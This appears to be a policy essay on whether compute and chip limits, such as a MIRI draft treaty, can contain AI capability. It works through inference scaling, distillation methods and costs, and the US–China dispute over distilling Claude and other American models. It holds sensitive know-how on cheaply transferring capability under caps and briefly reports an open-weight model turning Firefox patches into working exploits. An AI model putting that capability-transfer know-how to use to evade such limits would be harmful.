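However, all of this progress came from new models. Kimi K3 will need as much memory in 2030 as it does now, unless someone compresses it further. The lag to consumer hardware will therefore hold only while developers keep training small models, and a training limit could interfere with that only if it were low. A model with 3 billion active parameters, like Couch's version of Qwen 3.5, would need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold for the MIRI draft's main ban.

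### Using more inference per question

The owner of a fixed set of weights can also get better answers by using more computation on each question. Reasoning models, for example, write out long chains of working before they answer. Another method is to generate many answers and keep one that passes a check. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This helps only if the user can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program that must pass a set of tests and hard for a business plan. A model with agent tools can also run its own code, find its mistakes and try again.

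*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding, it estimates that 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. If these estimates are right, a model trained just within the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could, on some questions, perform like one trained with 10^26.

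This estimate rests largely on a 2023 Epoch analysis and on experiments with repeated sampling, both from before reasoning models became common. The Epoch analysis describes its worked example as purely illustrative, and the example mistakenly counts an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude instead of four.

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general idea better than the exact rate. Epoch's data on small models include several built on Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Versions that other developers had trained to reason at length had the same number of weights and scored about 60%. One of these was s1-32B, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained in 2025 on only a thousand worked examples. They then forced the model to think for longer without changing its weights, and its score on a mathematics competition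 rose from 50% to 57%. Most of the improvement over the original model, however, had come from the training. An old model may therefore need some modification before extra inference improves it much.

Extra inference also doesn't let a model solve every problem. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model given more inference could beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more training worked better. A hundredfold saving in training compute is best read as a result for favourable tasks, not as evidence that an old model can do everything a new one can.

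Recent small models appear to make up for their size partly by thinking more. In *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI*, Tunguz notes that Qwen3.8-27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights. He also tested local models on office tasks, and one with 35 billion weights used 993 tokens deliberating before a six-word answer. He pays for electricity and not for each token, so the extra deliberation mainly takes him more time.

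On a fixed number of chips, the user has to choose between more answers and better ones. At 1,900 tokens a second, the low estimate for the 16-chip cluster, Mistral Large 4 writes about 160 million tokens a day. That is enough for 160,000 answers that use a thousand tokens each, or 160 better answers that use a million tokens each. An output of 160 answers a day would be too low for a company with many customers, but it might be enough for a small group with one hard problem.

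### Having a capability and using it at scale

A chip limit can restrict services for very large numbers of people. To give 100 million customers 50,000 tokens a day each, a company running Mistral Large 4 would need between 31,000 and 490,000 H100s, depending on which row of the throughput table is most accurate. Running a million agents continuously would take 16,000 to 350,000 H100s. Even the low figures exceed the roughly 10,000 chips at which Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can reliably find a site.

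Operators could try to avoid detection by dividing the work among many small sites. Agents that work separately need little communication between them, unlike chips in a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference to block training while allowing inference, by limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. Running a million agents on scattered 16-chip clusters would still require at least a thousand clusters, and someone would have to buy, house and maintain them all. The MIRI draft would forbid networking the clusters to work together, but the practical obstacle is acquiring so many chips unnoticed.

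The limit would have to be much stricter than a freeze on new production, because the world already has many AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts their total memory bandwidth in March 2026 at 70 million terabytes a second, the equivalent of about 21 million H100s. In theory, that is enough to run at least 60 million agents on Mistral Large 4, and a freeze would leave the installed chips running for as long as they last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so companies would have to ration what they had under a freeze. They could still run large services with existing models.

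A chip limit does very little to stop one user or a small group from running an existing model. They need one or two servers for a large model or a gaming card for a small one, and no current proposal would take those away. In some fields, they could already do serious harm with that hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update, and the researchers used the model to turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases. The attacks need only one click from the victim. Each cost roughly $1,000, enough to rent 16 H100s for about a day at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour.

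A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the tasks models do today cost so little in absolute terms that, if any of them were catastrophic, the amount of inference would hardly matter. He adds that models are still far from being able to do catastrophic tasks. If he is right about both, a chip limit helps against dangers that grow with the number of copies running, such as mass fraud or a large workforce of automated researchers, but offers almost no protection against a harm that one copy could cause in a week.

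## How distillation puts capability into cheaper models

A gaming card doesn't have enough memory for Kimi K3, but it can hold a model with 30 billion weights trained on a larger model's outputs. This kind of distillation reduces both the compute needed to train a model of a given ability and the number of chips needed to run it. An existing large model can therefore help people stay under a cap on either. How much it helps depends partly on what access the trainer has to the larger model, and there are three main ways to do the distillation.

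### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added a "temperature" T to the softmax:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and q_i is its probability. Models normally run at T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives a logit of 6 to "Canberra", 3 to "Sydney" and −2 to "banana". Ignoring all other tokens, the probabilities are:

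| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| T = 4 | 62.2% | 29.4% | 8.4% |

In ordinary training, the student would learn only that the next word was "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a far more reasonable mistake than "banana". A higher temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to influence training.

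The trainer runs the same text through both models and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = λ × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − λ) × (−log q_correct)

The first part compares the teacher's probabilities p_i with the student's q_i, both at temperature T, and is smallest when they match. The second is the ordinary training loss, which uses the student's probability for the actual next token at T = 1. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Raising the temperature shrinks the first part's effect on the student's weights by a factor of T², so the formula multiplies that part by T² to compensate. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the ordinary loss counted much less than the comparison with the teacher.

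"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was trained to match the large one's probabilities, softened with a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after a correction for answering "3" too rarely. This correction was tuned on the test set, which slightly inflates the result. The smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits, which indicated, for example, how closely a particular 2 resembled a 3.

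To use this method on a language model, the trainer needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or at least for the most likely tokens, at every position in the text. In practice, this requires having the teacher's weights, because closed developers usually return only text, or at most the probabilities of a few top tokens. The method is also much easier to use if both models divide text into the same tokens.

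### Training on written answers

A cruder method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, the trainer discards the answers that fail a check, and the student trains on the rest as in ordinary fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this is not distillation in the original sense, but most people now use the word for it. Each token gives the student less information, because the text includes only the word the teacher chose and not the alternatives. But anyone who can buy answers from a closed model can use this method, whether or not the terms of service allow it.

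A model can learn much more from answers that include the working. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on plain question–answer pairs raised it only to 3%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the worked solutions brought its score to between 12% and 16%, hardly better than the 11% from question–answer pairs.

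The student model gained less capability than its jump on GSM8K suggests. Meta, which made the model, reported about 78% for its own post-trained version. The student's low starting score was therefore probably because it had not learned to work through a problem before answering, rather than because it couldn't do the arithmetic.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student trained on the teacher's text practises only on passages that a better model wrote. When it works alone and makes a small mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training, and the mistakes build up. On-policy distillation, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes, deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade it. Each token receives the reward:

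reward = log p_teacher − log p_student

The reward for each token the student writes is the natural log of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. If the student gave the token 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the reward is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gave it 90% instead, the reward is about +0.6. The student gets a reward for every token, whereas reinforcement learning with a checkable answer often gives a single reward for thousands of tokens.

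According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version scores only the token the student wrote. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses a version that takes more compute, comparing the two models on the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability at each point. Both require the teacher to assign probabilities to text the student wrote, which again usually means having the teacher's weights.

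Researchers have started to relax these requirements. *ActionOPD* (2026) has the teacher guide an agent's decisions instead of its individual tokens, so the two models need not share a vocabulary. Students with 4 and 8 billion weights gained 3.3 to 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks not used in training, and the stronger of two teachers produced better students.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further and uses only the teacher's outputs. The student consults the teacher during long tasks, and the training then uses that experience to score the student's own attempts. The student scored 59.8 without the teacher's help, against 55.4 for a version trained to imitate the teacher's responses. So people without the teacher's weights can now get some of the benefit of on-policy distillation, although the method also includes reinforcement learning on the tasks.

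| Method | What the student learns from | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for each token | Weights, in practice |
| Written answers | Text the teacher wrote | Outputs only |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's grades for the student's text | Usually weights; outputs only in some new versions |

For an open-weight teacher, all three are available to anyone who has downloaded it.

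### The cost of DeepSeek-R1's students

In the best-documented case, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 along with six smaller models trained on R1's answers. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives enough detail to work out what they cost.

DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 worked solutions. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks. The final set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. About half the samples were mathematics and a quarter were code.

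DeepSeek trained the students on this text with ordinary fine-tuning. A footnote in Epoch's newsletter says the students had access to R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes only written samples. The case therefore shows what someone can do with only a teacher's written outputs.

For the student with 32 billion weights, one pass through the data took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP (6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion). DeepSeek made two or three passes.

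| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One pass for the 32-billion student | 8 × 10^20 |
| Two or three passes | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 |
| MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 10^22 |
| MIRI draft: post-training ban | 10^23 |
| Training R1 (Epoch's estimate) | 4 × 10^24 |

One pass uses less than a tenth of the compute set as the monitoring threshold, and the full training uses between a sixth and a quarter of it. Training R1 took at least 1,600 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

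A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would finish in three to five days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost about $3,000 to $4,400. Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 510 gigabytes in total, which is well within the draft's 1,280-gigabyte limit. Creating the data took another 5,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $10,000.

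These figures leave out the student's own pre-training, which used the most compute. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already pre-trained. Alibaba said it trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model would have taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as R1. Anything above 5.2 trillion tokens would still put it over 10^24 FLOP.

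Cheap distillation therefore depends on an expensive base model that somebody has already trained. The MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would stop people from training another model like Qwen2.5-32B, but not from fine-tuning a copy they already have. The draft would also prohibit training better teachers and larger bases from scratch, so people could improve the existing bases only until they had distilled what they could from the existing teachers.

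### What smaller students lose

DeepSeek trained student models of different sizes on the same data. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, MATH-500 is a broader and easier set of mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
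| 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The loss is small down to 14 billion weights and then grows quickly. On AIME, the 32-billion and 14-billion students differ by less than one problem out of 30. On MATH-500, even the 7-billion student stays within five points of R1, because most of the problems are easy enough for it. Long solutions are harder for a small model, since it makes more errors per step and one error can ruin the answer. The smallest student's 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing.

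These students differ in their starting models as well as in size. The 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter students started from Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialised in mathematics, so general-purpose models of the same size might have done worse on AIME.

More inference can recover some of the loss. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. If the solutions were equally long, this took about 12 times as much arithmetic per problem as one attempt by R1. But the student's weights fit in 14 gigabytes, while R1's 671 billion parameters need several hundred gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

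Below a certain size, distillation can fail outright. *Solving Without Stopping*, a study from September 2026, used on-policy distillation on students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights. From one starting point, the 4-billion-weight student finished its reasoning in 65% of attempts before distillation but in only 23% late in training. The correct number often appeared early in the unfinished attempts, but the student kept writing until it hit the length limit. The answers it finished became more accurate, rising from 52% correct to as much as 70%, while the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-weight student's finished answers stayed close to zero. A better recipe might avoid the problem, but this one shows that a strong teacher does not guarantee a capable student.

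### Skill in the tested subjects and knowledge of everything else

The 1.5-billion-parameter student, small enough for a phone, scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics test, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best closed models of mid-2024. On GPQA-Diamond, the student scored 33.8%, well below GPT-4o's 49.9% and Claude's 65.0%, so the mathematics result alone overstates how well it compares with them.

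Factual recall probably suffers most. A model can use one general method for checking a calculation on thousands of problems, but it has to store each obscure fact separately, and a small model has less room. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 47.0% on SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, while the smaller o1-mini scored 7.0%. The gap was much narrower on GPQA-Diamond, at 75.7% to 60.0%. OpenAI has not explained in detail how it made o1-mini, so these scores are evidence about small reasoning models in general, not a clean test of distillation. A search tool can make up for some missing knowledge if the user knows what to look for.

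In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) measured the same effect more directly. They removed parts of a model and used distillation to restore its ability on quantitative finance tasks. As they removed more, finance performance declined gradually, while general knowledge scores collapsed much earlier. Training on written-out reasoning restored some of the general knowledge.

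A narrow student is a poor replacement for its teacher in most commercial uses, but the missing breadth may not matter to someone who wants one dangerous skill, as long as that skill does not require knowing many facts. Finding flaws in software probably requires less factual knowledge than laboratory biology does, though none of these studies tested either skill.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

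In 2023 the prevailing view of distillation from outputs was much more sceptical. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published that May, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged these models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and neat layout but got more facts wrong.

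DeepSeek's distilled models clearly gained more than style, because competition problems have right answers, and tone does not help a model find them. This time the data was almost 30 times larger, the solutions included long reasoning, DeepSeek had removed the wrong ones, and the base models were much stronger. The amount of data was probably not decisive, since s1-32B improved on the same base model with only a thousand examples.

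The later results narrow the 2023 finding. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for gains on tasks that the data covered well, and three-quarters of DeepSeek's samples were mathematics or code, so gains in those subjects fit their finding. They would not have predicted the improvement on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, from 47% for the base model to 62% for the 32-billion-parameter student, because science made up only about 1% of the samples. Working through a problem step by step seems to carry over to neighbouring subjects, but nothing in these results suggests that the student also gains facts it lacked.

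### What still needs reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tried to give the 32-billion-parameter base model the same skills without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million attempts in total. This cost more than distillation and produced a weaker model, which scored 47.0% on AIME against the distilled model's 72.6% and trailed it on every other reported benchmark.

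But distillation needs a teacher that has already learned to reason. R1 learned through reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going further may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students because it wanted to isolate the effect of distillation, but it expected that doing so would raise their scores substantially.

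Epoch AI argues that a company that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task will still need to build practice environments and run reinforcement learning in them. If so, a developer under a strict compute cap could catch up with existing teacher models but would have trouble surpassing them.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

R1's students got their ability from brief fine-tuning after ordinary pre-training. Distillation can also replace ordinary pre-training. The student then starts from random weights and learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout. Base models are the expensive part, so a large saving in pre-training would matter more to a treaty.

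The most thorough study of distillation is Apple's *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each student by its loss on real text, which is the average −log(probability) it gave the actual next token, so lower is better. Their fitted law uses the student's size, the number of tokens it trained on and the teacher's own loss to predict the student's loss to within about 1%. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for longer can work as well as a big one.

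With the rules of thumb for training and inference, the cost they consider is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of active weights in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher on the student's data, and train the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues find that when the compute for distilling a single student includes training the teacher, ordinary training always produces the better model. If the teacher already exists, distillation produces the better model up to a level of compute that rises with the size of the student. Beyond that level, ordinary training catches up. Once a teacher's weights are published, anyone can use it without having to train it, and limits on future chips cannot change that.

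In one set of experiments, improving the teacher helped the student at first but eventually made it worse, because the student could no longer match the teacher's predictions closely. The best available open-weight model may therefore be the wrong teacher for a very small student.

Running the teacher can also take considerable compute. If Kimi K3 taught a 4-billion-parameter student, each token would take about 208 billion FLOP for the teacher and 24 billion for the student. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the teacher's size and the amount of data account for most of the compute. Trainers can save the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for several students instead of running the teacher again for each one.

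The developers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, used distillation to make smaller versions of it. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes models with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights, each trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original 8-billion-weight model. The paper reports that they are 2 to 10 times cheaper than comparable small models from other developers, with competitive scores on multilingual tests.

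By the usual rule, training the 4-billion-parameter student took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP (the paper's own count is half that). A run that size would need approval under the MIRI draft, but it is 25 times below the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP. On the draft's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s could do it in about a month, plus the time to run the teacher. So the ban leaves plenty of room for new small base models, and inspectors could miss one trained on an undeclared cluster. But a distilled base model the size of Qwen2.5-32B would take about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or more than eight months on the same cluster, even with a tenth of the original's 18 trillion tokens.

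### How much compute distillation saves overall

Fine-tuning R1's students took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train R1, but the saving is far less than a thousandfold once the base model's training is included. A more useful number for a treaty is how much less total compute a developer needs to reach the same broad ability with a good teacher model.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation offers a several-fold saving. It "weakly guess[ed]" that distillation could not fully close the gap for companies with about a tenth of the leading developers' compute.

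Epoch admits that the evidence for this is thin. R1's Qwen students imply a severalfold saving in pre-training compute on GPQA-Diamond but a more than hundredfold saving on MATH, so the result depends largely on the benchmark. For a wider range of tasks, Epoch uses Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so sixfold is an upper bound for that case. Epoch also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which are fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer weights than the full versions. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks. The Olmo 3 comparison is in tokens and the "mini" comparison is in weights, and neither converts neatly into FLOP.

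Pistillo and Villalobos reached a similar range from a legal angle. They recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times when counting the compute behind a model that builds on another. This is a cautious upper limit for rule-making, so it is consistent with Epoch's lower guess about what companies typically achieve.

If distillation cuts the compute needed fivefold, a developer training just under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP could roughly match ordinary training at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than R1 used. That equals about a year and a half of progress in algorithms at the threefold yearly rate the draft assumes. The gains from distillation and from algorithms may overlap, since some of the measured progress in algorithms could come from distillation. A training cap would still hold back the frontier, but its drafters would have to set it several times below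 the compute that ordinary training needs to reach the capability they want to prevent.

Epoch doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth of abilities. It also notes that leading developers can restrict their strongest models to themselves or selected customers, which would leave everyone else with weaker models to distill from.

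## Distillation of closed US models by Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since 2022. American companies and officials allege that Chinese developers have nonetheless trained models on the outputs of Claude and rival American models. If so, this is the best observed case of developers gaining capability despite a limit on chips. But most of the observers have a stake in the matter. The limit is also looser than a treaty's would be, since Chinese companies still make some chips and rent others abroad.

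### Anthropic's count

In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that it had evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", as Defense One (2026) reported. On 23 February Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies.

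| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic did not break down the accounts by company, except to put Moonshot's in the hundreds.

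Anthropic gives fairly specific evidence about who sent the requests. It says that data attached to them led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. It also says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic had to infer the purpose of the requests from their pattern. They were repetitive, very numerous and concentrated on the skills most useful for training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary heavy user might do that too, though presumably not from fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not publish its logs, so outsiders cannot check the count.

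### The White House memo and the September advisory

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He named no companies. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, he conceded that the resulting models lack the full capabilities of the originals. ASIS International's summary says he complained that they seem comparable on selected benchmarks and cost far less.

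In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the allegations against each company.

| Company | American models it allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
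|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok versions | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | GPT-4o; Claude Fable 5; many others | Training Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and agent skills in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini versions | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Coding and agent skills in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

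Several of the models listed as teachers in the DeepSeek row, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not yet exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have distilled the original R1 from them. It could have used them for the updated versions it later published under similar names, but that would not explain the original release, which was the one that first alarmed Washington.

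Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, less than seven weeks before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes months, so if Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Fable 5, as alleged, it probably did so only in the last stages of training.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek's technical report for V3 had said that the figure covered the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

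The agencies' only statement on the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they offered no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory is also only partly independent of Anthropic's account, because some of it repeats what companies had already disclosed, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

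### What Chinese documents describe

The evidence that is easiest to check comes from Chinese authors. In November 2026 Reuters reported that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, based on its review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. The Straits Times ran the article as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

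In one of the papers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. Even if each example were 5,000 tokens long, one pass through the data would take about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP (6 × 72 billion × 54 million), less than 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring.

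Alibaba researchers published a paper in April 2025 on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the delivery company Meituan and elsewhere used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents to train a smaller model to do the same task.

These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at a leading developer, openly used outputs from American models. They are weak evidence for the larger charge, because a few thousand published examples are far less data than billions of tokens. The government documents are also weak evidence. Eight Chinese agencies issued a manufacturing policy in January that supports distillation for industrial use, but Reuters found no instruction to distill American models.

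### China's denial and its counter-charge

China's commerce ministry responded to the Kimi K3 accusation on 27 July by accusing many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. It replied to the September advisory the day after it was issued. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* has the fuller version of that reply. The ministry called the charges groundless in fact and law and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It said that American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, and it accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a monopoly on computing power.

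The ministry argued both that the allegations are false and that the conduct is normal. It made the second argument at length but did not answer the specific claims about traced accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The defence that distillation is normal has considerable support. Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites two American academic models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna. Both were trained on material from OpenAI's GPT models, and nobody called that a threat to national security. The article also notes that no clear legal precedent settles whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes its intellectual property.

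Its main example of Americans distilling Chinese models is less apt. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model by further training the downloaded weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is a different process from distillation. Cursor's co-founder admitted using Kimi only after developers noticed. Permissions also differ, since DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

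The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Kimi and MiniMax undercut Anthropic on price, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip controls it already supported. The Fudan article adds that a company spending billions on training loses much of its return if rivals can get similar abilities cheaply. It also notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. All this is a good reason to want someone else to verify Anthropic's counts, though it doesn't make them wrong. Chinese ministries and state media have an equally obvious interest in denying them.

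Chinese officials were slightly more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments. In September, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry was willing to have "constructive and professional discussions" on AI and would retaliate if Washington punished Chinese companies.

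Little seems to have come of that offer so far. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue in November, and on 19 November they met during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither government announced a major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its chip controls again three days before the meeting.

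### How much of the catching up it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the September advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

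Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, published *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on his site Interconnects the day of Anthropic's post. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all attributable to MiniMax and Moonshot. He thinks this amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since his institute's Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of comparable fine-tuning data. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

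The total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. If the exchanges averaged 5,355 tokens, like the samples DeepSeek used to train the models distilled from R1, the total would be about 90 billion tokens, still 20 times the data used to train those models. The true total could be higher, because Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected, and only on Claude.

Lambert's view of DeepSeek is debatable, because s1-32B improved after training on a thousand examples, and the models distilled from R1 improved after training on 800,000. By those standards, 150,000 good answers are plenty to teach a model a new skill. But R1 could already reason well, so DeepSeek had less to gain from more examples of reasoning than the developer of a weaker model would.

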